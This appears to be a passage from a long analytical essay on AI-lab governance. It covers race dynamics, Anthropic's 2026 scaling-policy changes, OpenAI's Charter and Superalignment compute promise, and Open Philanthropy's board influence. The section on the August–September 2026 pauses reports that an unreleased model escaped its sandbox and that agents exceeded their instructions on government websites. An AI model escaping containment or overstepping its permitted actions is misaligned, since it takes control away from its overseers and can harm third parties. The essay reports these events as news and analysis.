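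In other cases, the evidence that a rival responded is the order of events. Meta released its Llama model three months after ChatGPT, but it had already published a large language model in May 2022. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, but the hedge fund behind it was buying AI chips before ChatGPT appeared. Both may have moved faster because of OpenAI, but the dates aren't enough to establish that.

Strictly speaking, the belief that rivals would not speed up was wrong, since Google hurried and relaxed its checks. It is unclear how much time was lost as a result. Google's documented reaction came seven years after OpenAI's founding, and part of it was releasing technology it already had.

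### What the critics predicted

OpenAI's critics wrote mostly about openness. On 17 December 2015, six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?". He predicted that if AI went quickly from human level to something far more powerful, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would let the most careless developer set the pace, because they would always be the first to use the latest design. He granted that if progress was slow and control was easy, openness would stop anyone from monopolising the technology.

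On 2 January 2016, someone the court record doesn't name sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. The sender warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might "increase the risk to the world", and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He restated Alexander's argument fairly and conceded the main point, writing that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He added that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing helped with recruitment for the time being. Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

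This answers Alexander well but does not address the problem of rivals. A secretive OpenAI competes with Google just as much as an open one, and perhaps more, because it keeps its advantages. Neither Alexander nor the anonymous sender had predicted that Google would hurry because OpenAI existed. They expected the danger to grow in a different way, and the remedy for that, publishing less, would not have kept Google from hurrying.

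Bostrom came closer in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (*Global Policy*, 2017). He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the competition so close when advanced AI arrived that nobody could win while using a safety method that slowed development or reduced performance. This was a prediction about rivals, but it came too late to influence the founding of OpenAI.

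The race model, in which extra teams make each team less careful, was the warning that came in time. Bostrom set it out in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with graphs for two and five teams. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015, three months before he proposed OpenAI to Musk. The failure was therefore a *warned* one for safety checks, but only *inferable* for speed, because the model doesn't cover timing or spending. Musk's own urgency about DeepMind should have been enough of a clue about speed.

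### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's founders knew that a new laboratory might speed up the others, so their case for founding the company depended on a benefit large enough to outweigh that danger. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back, using it for safety research until the gap with public models had narrowed.

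Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the benefit of a company that builds AI carefully as a "Race to the Top". The company publishes its safety methods, and others adopt them. Its practices attract the best researchers, so competitors have to adopt similar practices to recruit. Its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. If this worked, Anthropic would make AI safer overall than it would be without the company. For example, when a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

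This is the chief executive's account nearly six years later, published in the same month that the company sold shares to the public. He admits a tension in his argument: although a leading company pulls others upward with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic thereby draws others into two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is still badly inadequate.

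The race model gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic had to achieve to offset its own entry. Safety methods that slow a team less would appear in the model as a higher *µ*. If Anthropic was the fifth serious team, *µ* had to rise by a quarter to cancel out its arrival, and by more for the company to do any good. Nobody has measured whether *µ* rose that much.

Rivals did copy some of Anthropic's safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons, and laws in California and New York and a European code of practice now require developers to publish such frameworks. The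 claim that Anthropic caused these changes rests partly on timing. The British government was asking companies for such policies before its AI summit that November, so some would probably have appeared without Anthropic. Still, Anthropic published first, and its competitors' documents look a lot like its own.

### What the 2026 policy dropped

Anthropic's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, according to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and no longer contains that sentence. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following"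 the recommendations on its own.

The gap between the two lists is widest for AI that could do the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that not even the most powerful states could cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep records of all critical development work, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

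In the policy's introduction, Anthropic gives the reason as a "collective action problem". In the earlier version, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. But Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others go on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

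An appendix lists the circumstances in which Anthropic will still hold back:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.
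- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Yet the founders' argument was about that case, and it is also where the leader in the race model takes the fewest precautions. The promise to delay while ahead closely matches the model's formula, in which the size of the lead limits caution. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

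The change has reasonable defenders. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment but did not lower any existing safeguard. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also had practical reasons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but slower laboratory trials have not shown whether the danger is real. The top level of security may be impossible without help from governments. Anthropic chose to admit these difficulties rather than define the later safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply.

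The logic is partly sound, since stopping alone in a close race may achieve little. But the race to the top was supposed to make burdensome safeguards normal by example, and a company that accepts them only when others do no longer sets that example. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic's employees never described the old policy as depending on what others did. The commenter is mostly right. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without comparable ones, but few readers would have thought the footnote represented the policy. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its framework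 by April 2025.

The belief that rivals would copy safeguards *holds in part*. They copied documents, tests and filters, which cost fairly little, but no company has accepted a binding duty to stop while a competitor catches up. The shortfall was *warned* about in 2019, when Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then working with OpenAI, published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety, and that fixing this might mean solving collective action problems between companies. Dario and Daniela Amodei worked at OpenAI at the time, and Askell joined Anthropic in its first year. In 2026, Anthropic used the term "collective action problem" to explain why it could not keep its promise.

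### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" in the last stage before AGI. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

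In the race model, this lowers both enmity and the number of teams when it matters most. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended doing so by having teams merge or agree on common aims. The problem is that OpenAI itself would judge whether the other project shared its values, whether it was careful, and how likely it was to succeed, and a favorable judgment on all three would mean giving up the prize. The same Charter states that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence on safety. A laboratory that believes this will find it hard to conclude that a competitor deserves to win. No competitor is known to have made the same promise.

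In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause and the cap on investors' returns among the arrangements that kept its incentives in line with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise to assist. There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

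OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were a small test of how rivals behave when a leading laboratory slows down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with competitors, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

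On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, people would know the call was a bid to capture the regulators.

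In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for three things. Each company should let outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access. Companies in democracies should agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with legal help from governments. And democracies should seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) report that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. They also quote Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, who objected to a few powerful laboratories from one country setting the rules for everyone. Within days the industry was openly divided, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

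Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). President Trump told reporters that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Training resumed on 1 October.

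There is no public sign that Anthropic, Google or xAI stopped training during either pause. They may have slowed down quietly, since companies rarely disclose their training schedules. They also had little reason to stop, because the pauses were short and followed accidents at OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown, so an agreement that froze everyone's position would have suited it. That is a reason to discount its public statements, though a leader that proposes limits on its own field still gives something up. Some of the cooperation was also real, as Amodei writes that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November.

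Whether rivals will cooperate when AGI is close is *undecided*. The companies have agreed to let outsiders watch, which requires little of them and makes later agreements easier to check. None is known to have yielded to a rival, as OpenAI's Charter promised to do. If they don't, the failure will be *inferable*, because OpenAI's promise would be hardest to keep when AGI was close. Sutskever and Brockman had seen the same weakness in Musk's promise to give up control seven months before the Charter.

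## Expecting influence to outlast commercial pressure

Several people who worried about the dangers of AI backed or joined the leading laboratories because they expected to influence them. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI put Karnofsky on the board. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI, with Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike leading the work. Some early investors in DeepMind and Anthropic wanted a voice inside companies whose work they thought might be dangerous. They all relied on their influence surviving *commercial pressure*, the pull on an organisation's choices from investors, customers, staff equity and rivals' products. But competing with Google costs money, and a laboratory that finds a richer backer has less reason to listen to its earlier ones.

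### Open Philanthropy's argument

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership and general support of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join the board, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director, and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", although it thought the money would probably do some good by itself.

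Its argument ran roughly as follows:

1. AI that transforms society might arrive within 20 years, and work on its risks matters most if it does.
2. If it arrives that soon, OpenAI will probably be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that only study the risks.
3. OpenAI's leaders are "highly value-aligned" with Open Philanthropy.
4. A funder that works closely with OpenAI can help to shape its approach to safety and governance.
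5. Therefore the partnership is worth $30 million.

The second step was a very good forecast. OpenAI had only about fifty staff and no product to sell, and it became one of the most important companies in the world.

The fourth step also relies on a premise that Open Philanthropy did not state: to be useful, influence gained in 2017 had to last until OpenAI faced the decisions that mattered, or change the organisation so deeply that later leaders would make those decisions well. Open Philanthropy was thinking about the next 20 years but had promised money for three. If the crucial decision were equally likely to fall in any of those 20 years, there would be a 15% chance that it fell within the three funded years.

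Open Philanthropy thought about the long run. It wrote that it found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and that working closely with OpenAI would put it in a better position to react to whatever happened. This is a sensible reason to want influence, but it does not explain what would preserve that influence once OpenAI had other funding.

The choice of general support also mattered. If Open Philanthropy had restricted the money to safety research, as OpenAI first suggested, the grant would have paid for some of that research even if the partnership came to nothing. OpenAI could have offset the restriction by moving its own money out of safety. But a funder could have checked how many safety researchers OpenAI employed before and after the grant, which is much easier than checking whether anyone listened to a director.

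### How a funder's leverage decays

Open Philanthropy's grant of $10 million a year was worth nearly a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017, when cloud computing alone took $7.9 million, about a quarter of its expenses. Open Philanthropy often hesitates to provide too much of any organisation's budget, but it noted that OpenAI had significant other sources of money and was comfortable with the share it was providing. This caution keeps charities from depending on a single donor, but it also limits what the donor can ask for.

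Suppose a funder gives *g* a year, and the laboratory could replace a fraction *r* of that if the funder left. Losing the funder then costs the laboratory

*g* × (1 − *r*)

a year, and it has a financial reason to agree to a request only if the request costs less than that. With *g* at $10 million and *r* at 0.4, the threat of leaving is worth $6 million. If the funder asks for ten more safety researchers at $400,000 each, the laboratory should agree.

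Once a large company offers to invest, *r* might rise to 0.98, which reduces the value of the same threat to $200,000. The requests that matter also become more expensive to grant. By late 2023 OpenAI was earning more than $100 million a month, so a three-month delay to a product that brought in most of its sales could have cost it nearly $300 million. A funder giving $10 million a year could not have bought such a delay, even if nobody else had been willing to replace the money.

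OpenAI's need for money grew about as quickly as in this example. In December 2018 Musk told it to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to OpenAI. Microsoft's first $1 billion was 100 times Open Philanthropy's annual payment, and its $13 billion by 2023 was 1,300 times that payment. By then the three-year grant had ended, so Open Philanthropy had no payments left to withhold.

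An email from September 2017 suggests that Karnofsky tried to use money as leverage while he could. Two days after the for-profit talks with Musk collapsed, Zilis told Musk what Altman had said to her about fundraising. Karnofsky, she wrote, "was irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, but had not firmly committed. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million.

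This is Zilis's summary of Altman's account, and Altman had an interest in telling Musk's side that other donors were available. If it is accurate, Karnofsky was relying on an offer of new money to keep OpenAI a non-profit within six months of the grant, and the price was already more than three times what Open Philanthropy had paid. The founders' quarrel with Musk is enough to explain why OpenAI remained a non-profit for another eighteen months. It created the capped-profit company in March 2019, two years into the grant and with Karnofsky on the board. The public record does not show how he voted, and he may have thought the cap and the non-profit's control met his objection.

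### What one vote adds

The advantage of a board seat over a grant is that a director can still vote after the money has run out. By mid-2021 OpenAI had nine directors, including Karnofsky. His vote would decide a question only if the other eight split four to four. If each voted independently and was equally likely to vote either way, that would happen 27% of the time. If each had an 80% chance of siding with management, it would happen 4.6% of the time, and if each had a 90% chance, only 0.5% of the time.

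On most important questions, a lone director has to persuade colleagues. Karnofsky was well placed to do this because he would visit weekly and learn more than most part-time directors do. He planned to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), careful study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. But colleagues are harder to persuade when a competitor is about to release a better product.

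Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic. He invited Helen Toner to take his place, according to the encyclopedia entry *Helen Toner*, and OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September that she was joining the board. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which had also paid $55 million to set up the Georgetown University research centre that employed her. No public document gives Open Philanthropy a right to choose Karnofsky's successor, so its formal link with the board probably ended when he left.

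The informal link lasted until November 2023, when Toner cast one of the four votes to dismiss Altman. The succession that began with the 2017 grant helped decide what was probably the most important vote in OpenAI's history, though Altman later returned as CEO. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, dates the end of Toner's term to 29 November. Together, she and Karnofsky served for a little under seven years, about a third of the 20-year period that Open Philanthropy had in mind.

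### Trusting OpenAI's leaders

If a funder cannot force a laboratory to do something, it has to trust the leaders to want to do it. Open Philanthropy's statement that OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned" was therefore a separate premise, based partly on their interest in AI's effects on society and their concern about its risks. The two organisations had disagreed in 2015, when OpenAI strongly emphasised distributing AI widely. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected some to appear later.

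Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising laboratories for a partnership. It also consulted other laboratories and safety organisations. Someone other than the grant's investigator wrote the public explanation, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication.

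These ties gave Karnofsky better information about daily life at OpenAI than almost any outside funder could have had. But friends who share a house are likely to share opinions. Suppose a funder starts with a 60% chance that a laboratory's leaders share its aims. A friend on the staff vouches for them. If he would do so 95% of the time when they share the funder's aims and 60% of the time when they don't, the chance rises to 70%. A second friend vouching for them would raise it to 79% if he had reached his view independently, but would hardly change it if he had formed that view by talking with the first.

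It is also unclear which leaders the funder was trusting. Karnofsky's close friends at OpenAI were researchers, while Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever ran the organisation. Brockman and Sutskever worked with Altman constantly and had far more evidence about him than a new director would, and they already doubted his judgement in September 2017. Nothing in the released emails shows that Karnofsky knew about their doubts.

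Amodei and Christiano left OpenAI around the turn of 2021, within a year of the grant's end. Their presence had made OpenAI look trustworthy, but they could no longer influence it from inside. Karnofsky had married the fiancée whose relationship to him Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017, and she was now a co-founder of a competitor. He had to leave OpenAI's board because of the same relationships that had brought him onto it.

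By November 2023 the premise had failed in Altman's case, since the director Karnofsky had invited voted to remove him for a lack of candour. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that senior staff at Altman's first company, Loopt, had twice urged its board to dismiss him. A few calls to former colleagues in 2017 might have uncovered this. But complaints about young founders are common, and these would not have established what he would do with a far larger company, so the failure was only weakly *inferable*.

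Karnofsky now tells people not to trust him in this way. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded after he joined Anthropic, the interviewer asked about his wife's stake in the company, worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about bias "totally legitimate" and said that people should listen to his reasons and consider how his views might be distorted. That would have been good advice for a funder assessing OpenAI in 2017.

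### Hoffman's objection

The best-known early criticism of the grant concerned what OpenAI received besides money. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the blogger Ben Hoffman noted that $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. He thought the low price meant that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's approval as a safety project, while some people took it to mean that Open Philanthropy had got a bargain. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

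In the comments, Hoffman said he expected this to mislead newcomers, but not to change the minds of people who already followed AI safety. A year later, someone deciding where to give or work might see that Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI as part of its safety programme, and take that as an endorsement. If Open Philanthropy also funded the other safety organisations and none of them criticised OpenAI, the newcomer might think the whole field agreed.

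A friend of people on both sides replied that OpenAI had famous founders and plenty of money, and was hiring whomever it wanted, so it hardly needed legitimacy from a charity. The friend suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice and used the grant as an excuse for not offering board seats to others. Hoffman accepted that much of this was probably true but thought it was consistent with his account. He argued that OpenAI could have invited Karnofsky to visit if it had wanted only advice, and that by becoming a donor and a director, Karnofsky publicly supported it.

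Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI did not have a billion dollars in the bank. Donations to the non-profit eventually came to only about $130 million, by OpenAI's own count, so Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of them. Hoffman's answer was that if the money was a significant sum to OpenAI, then Open Philanthropy had helped to expand an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous, and it would have to defend that instead.

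Defenders of the grant mostly deny that it expanded OpenAI much. OpenAI was more than a year old in March 2017, so the grant could not have created it. Someone who later reread the correspondence and questioned Karnofsky about it thought that, without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised money and created its for-profit company somewhat earlier. Other donors might also have given more. On this view, the grant did not speed OpenAI up and may have slowed it down. Altman apparently would have loved to have Karnofsky on the board at the time but would not have minded much if he declined.

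A critic of this defence compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a spectacular result that attracts investors, a laboratory with $100 million has a 63% chance of at least one such result, and one with $130 million has a 73% chance. The reply was that laboratories often raise money on smaller successes and a good story, and that OpenAI therefore did not need a spectacular result to survive.

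However, Open Philanthropy's defenders cannot claim both that the grant made no difference to OpenAI and that it bought a lasting say. If OpenAI could easily have managed without the money, Open Philanthropy had very little to threaten it with, and its influence depended on Altman's goodwill from the start. If the money mattered, Open Philanthropy had some leverage, but also some responsibility for what OpenAI did with the money. It might have had a little of both.

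Karnofsky offered a different defence in *Holden Karnofsky*, a January 2023 podcast interview, when Patel asked him about grants that might do harm. He conceded that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents, and that the company likely to have replaced it would have cared less about the risks. He also said that whether the grant was good is a separate question from whether OpenAI was good for the world, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

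This is fair, because someone can regret that a laboratory exists and still want a sensible person on its board, but it does not answer Hoffman's point about approval. One later defender of the grant, who thought it was quite possibly Open Philanthropy's best, estimated that people motivated by concern for humanity's long-term future had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. He thought most of them would have been there without the grant, and that the money itself had a tiny effect by comparison. If he is even roughly right about the staff, the grant could have mattered more through a small effect on where talented people chose to work than through the $30 million.

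Nobody has measured how many people joined OpenAI because of Open Philanthropy's approval, so Hoffman's prediction is *undecided*. He published it in April 2017, a month after Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so the original grant doesn't count as a warned failure. Open Philanthropy could still have used his criticism in its yearly reviews, for example by stating publicly what it disliked about OpenAI.

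### The promised review

One of three questions Open Philanthropy planned to ask during the grant was whether the partnership had "resulted in concrete differences in OpenAI's activities and/or changes in our thinking". There is little public evidence on this. People close to Open Philanthropy have said that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and a colleague of his reportedly said that his board seat had led to good changes she couldn't describe because of confidentiality. Outsiders cannot check this, and even directors who were present often cannot tell whether a decision would have gone differently without them.

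Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he was now "less positive" about unusual governance structures for AI companies. He had once liked them partly because few other ideas seemed solid, but had since become more aware that they can go wrong in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash. He still did not think they were useless.

Open Philanthropy also planned to ask whether OpenAI was still "one of the few leading AI research groups" in talent and in its chances of building transformative AI. OpenAI clearly was, as it released GPT-3, the most capable language model of its day, in the summer of 2020, a few months after the three-year term ended. Influence over OpenAI therefore became more valuable around the time Open Philanthropy stopped paying for it.

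Open Philanthropy's remaining question was "How well-aligned are we with OpenAI's leadership on key issues" related to AI risk. The departures of Amodei and Christiano suggest that the two were less aligned by the end of 2020, and Toner's vote suggests that they were poorly aligned by 2023. Open Philanthropy has not answered the question itself.

Open Philanthropy had planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of its term, to decide whether to renew it. No such review has appeared in public, and Open Philanthropy made no further grant to OpenAI. It may have been disappointed, or it may just as easily have decided that a company with a billion dollars from Microsoft no longer needed charity. A published explanation would have helped the investors and donors who faced a similar choice about Anthropic in 2021.

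The premise that Open Philanthropy would keep its influence *failed*, because its last known link to the board ended in 2023, before OpenAI built its most powerful systems. The failure was *inferable* in 2017, because the funding had an end date, the board seat belonged to one person, and OpenAI's backers had already pledged more than thirty times the grant. Even so, some influence over OpenAI's first years may well have been worth $30 million to a funder that was willing, as Open Philanthropy wrote, to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

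### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's next large safety commitment involved its own staff. In July 2023 the company created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and researchers need a great deal of it to test their ideas on large systems. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

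The promise was smaller than many people assumed because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the promise was worth 20 units in total, or five a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year, the promise would have covered 5% of that year's use.

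| Growth in OpenAI's yearly compute | Total over four years | Share promised to the effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 5% |
| Doubles every year | 1,500 | 1.3% |
| Quadruples every year | 8,500 | 0.2% |

The team reportedly received far less compute than even this wording suggested. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI never gave it close to a fifth of the compute the company had secured. The team got an ordinary allocation, which OpenAI reconsidered every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between the quarterly meetings. It published some research, including experiments on whether a weaker AI model could control a stronger one, but had to give up more ambitious ideas.

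One of these people said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the second reading, the team would have had no grounds for complaint before the summer of 2026. A company can easily make a promise like this because nobody can say on a given day that it has fallen behind.

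Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage grew worse after the board failed to remove Altman. Sutskever had voted against Altman and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough standing to fight for its share. But another source said the trouble had existed from the beginning. If so, the boardroom dispute cannot be the main explanation. Demand for chips is more likely. ChatGPT had become extremely popular, and OpenAI could not serve customers or train its next model on chips that the team was using for experiments.

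Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI broke up the team, which still had about 25 members, and moved its work into the company's other research groups. Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was building more than theories about future ones.

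Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on the safety of general AI had left by August. William Saunders, another former researcher, asked Congress to act that September. He told a Senate committee that the team's leaders had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed", and that the whole industry, not just OpenAI, was under pressure to develop AI quickly (Saunders, 2024).

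Equity was supposed to attract good people to OpenAI's mission, but it also discouraged them from telling anyone that the mission was in trouble. Departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and OpenAI could take back their vested shares if they broke it. Altman said that he had not known about this clause and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never used it, and that he would have it removed. But several of Kahn's sources had insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their shares.

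In a July 2024 letter that Senator Schatz's office published, several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety. OpenAI answered that it was keeping the promise and had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this on 1 August (NDTV, 2024). The company did not say how much compute it had provided.

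The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's reading, since it said that many teams would contribute. But it promised the compute for controlling superintelligent AI and called the new team the company's main research bet on that problem. Making current products behave well is useful, but OpenAI would have to do it anyway to sell them, so if that work counts towards the 20%, the promise required very little.

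OpenAI strictly has until July 2027 to deliver the compute, but for Sutskever and Leike the premise failed within a year, when their team was disbanded. The failure was *inferable*, although nobody appears to have predicted it in writing. The executives who made the promise also decided every quarter whether to keep it, and they had paying customers asking for the same chips. In July 2023, the team's leaders could have had one awkward conversation to ask for a written schedule with a minimum for each quarter. If the company had refused, they would have learned how reliable the promise was before they announced it.

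In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said that people who joined a company because it had a greater need for safety staff seemed to feel worse about the result than people who chose a more responsible company. He therefore suggested that eight or nine out of ten such people should go to the most responsible company they can find, and one or two to the others. He works for Anthropic, which benefits from this advice, but the record at OpenAI gives it some support.

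### Investors who wanted a say

Shares seem to put a funder in a stronger position than a grant does, because they carry votes and do not expire after three years. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype and later a major donor to research on AI risk, invested in DeepMind in its early years and served as a director. He has described such investments as a way to follow what the companies were doing and to argue for safety from the inside. Musk also told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit.

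By then Google had bought all of the company's shares. Musk and Tallinn had lost whatever votes they had, and only the founders' agreement with Google remained to protect what they cared about. This failure was easy to foresee, because most venture-backed companies that succeed do so by finding a buyer, and a buyer of the whole company removes every earlier investor. Shareholders who want lasting influence need the power to block a sale, which small early investors rarely have.

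Tallinn tried again with Anthropic, leading its first large investment round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024. One argument for such investments is that they displace money from people who care less about safety. This works only while careful investors can provide all the money a company needs. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, more than sixty times the size of the 2021 round.

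Shares can also change hands, and the original investor's motives then count for little. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent donor to work on AI risk, put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022 through his cryptocurrency businesses. The businesses collapsed that November, and in 2024 their administrators sold the stake to repay creditors. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, a state investment fund of Abu Dhabi. The new owners gained no control because Anthropic had given Bankman-Fried non-voting shares.

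Tallinn has been frank about his doubts. In March 2023 he signed the same open letter as Musk calling for a pause, but Anthropic did not announce one. The next month he told Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that founding another company was also a form of proliferation. He was not sure that Anthropic or anyone else should be doing such dangerous work.

His bet on Anthropic *holds in part*. The founders he backed still run the company, and they have kept more of their original concerns than most start-ups do. The investment may have succeeded if he was relying on their judgement. But he had good reason not to expect that he could stop them when he disagreed, because Google's purchase of DeepMind had ended his say there seven years earlier.

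## Expecting the mission to be affordable

Most of the early donors and investors lost their influence over the laboratories, which came to need far more money than those backers could give. OpenAI's founders did not expect this. They chose a non-profit on the premise that donations could pay for frontier AI research. If this *cost premise* was true, OpenAI would never have to choose between its mission and an investor's interests. In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "free from financial obligations" and said this would help it focus on doing good.

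### A billion-dollar pledge

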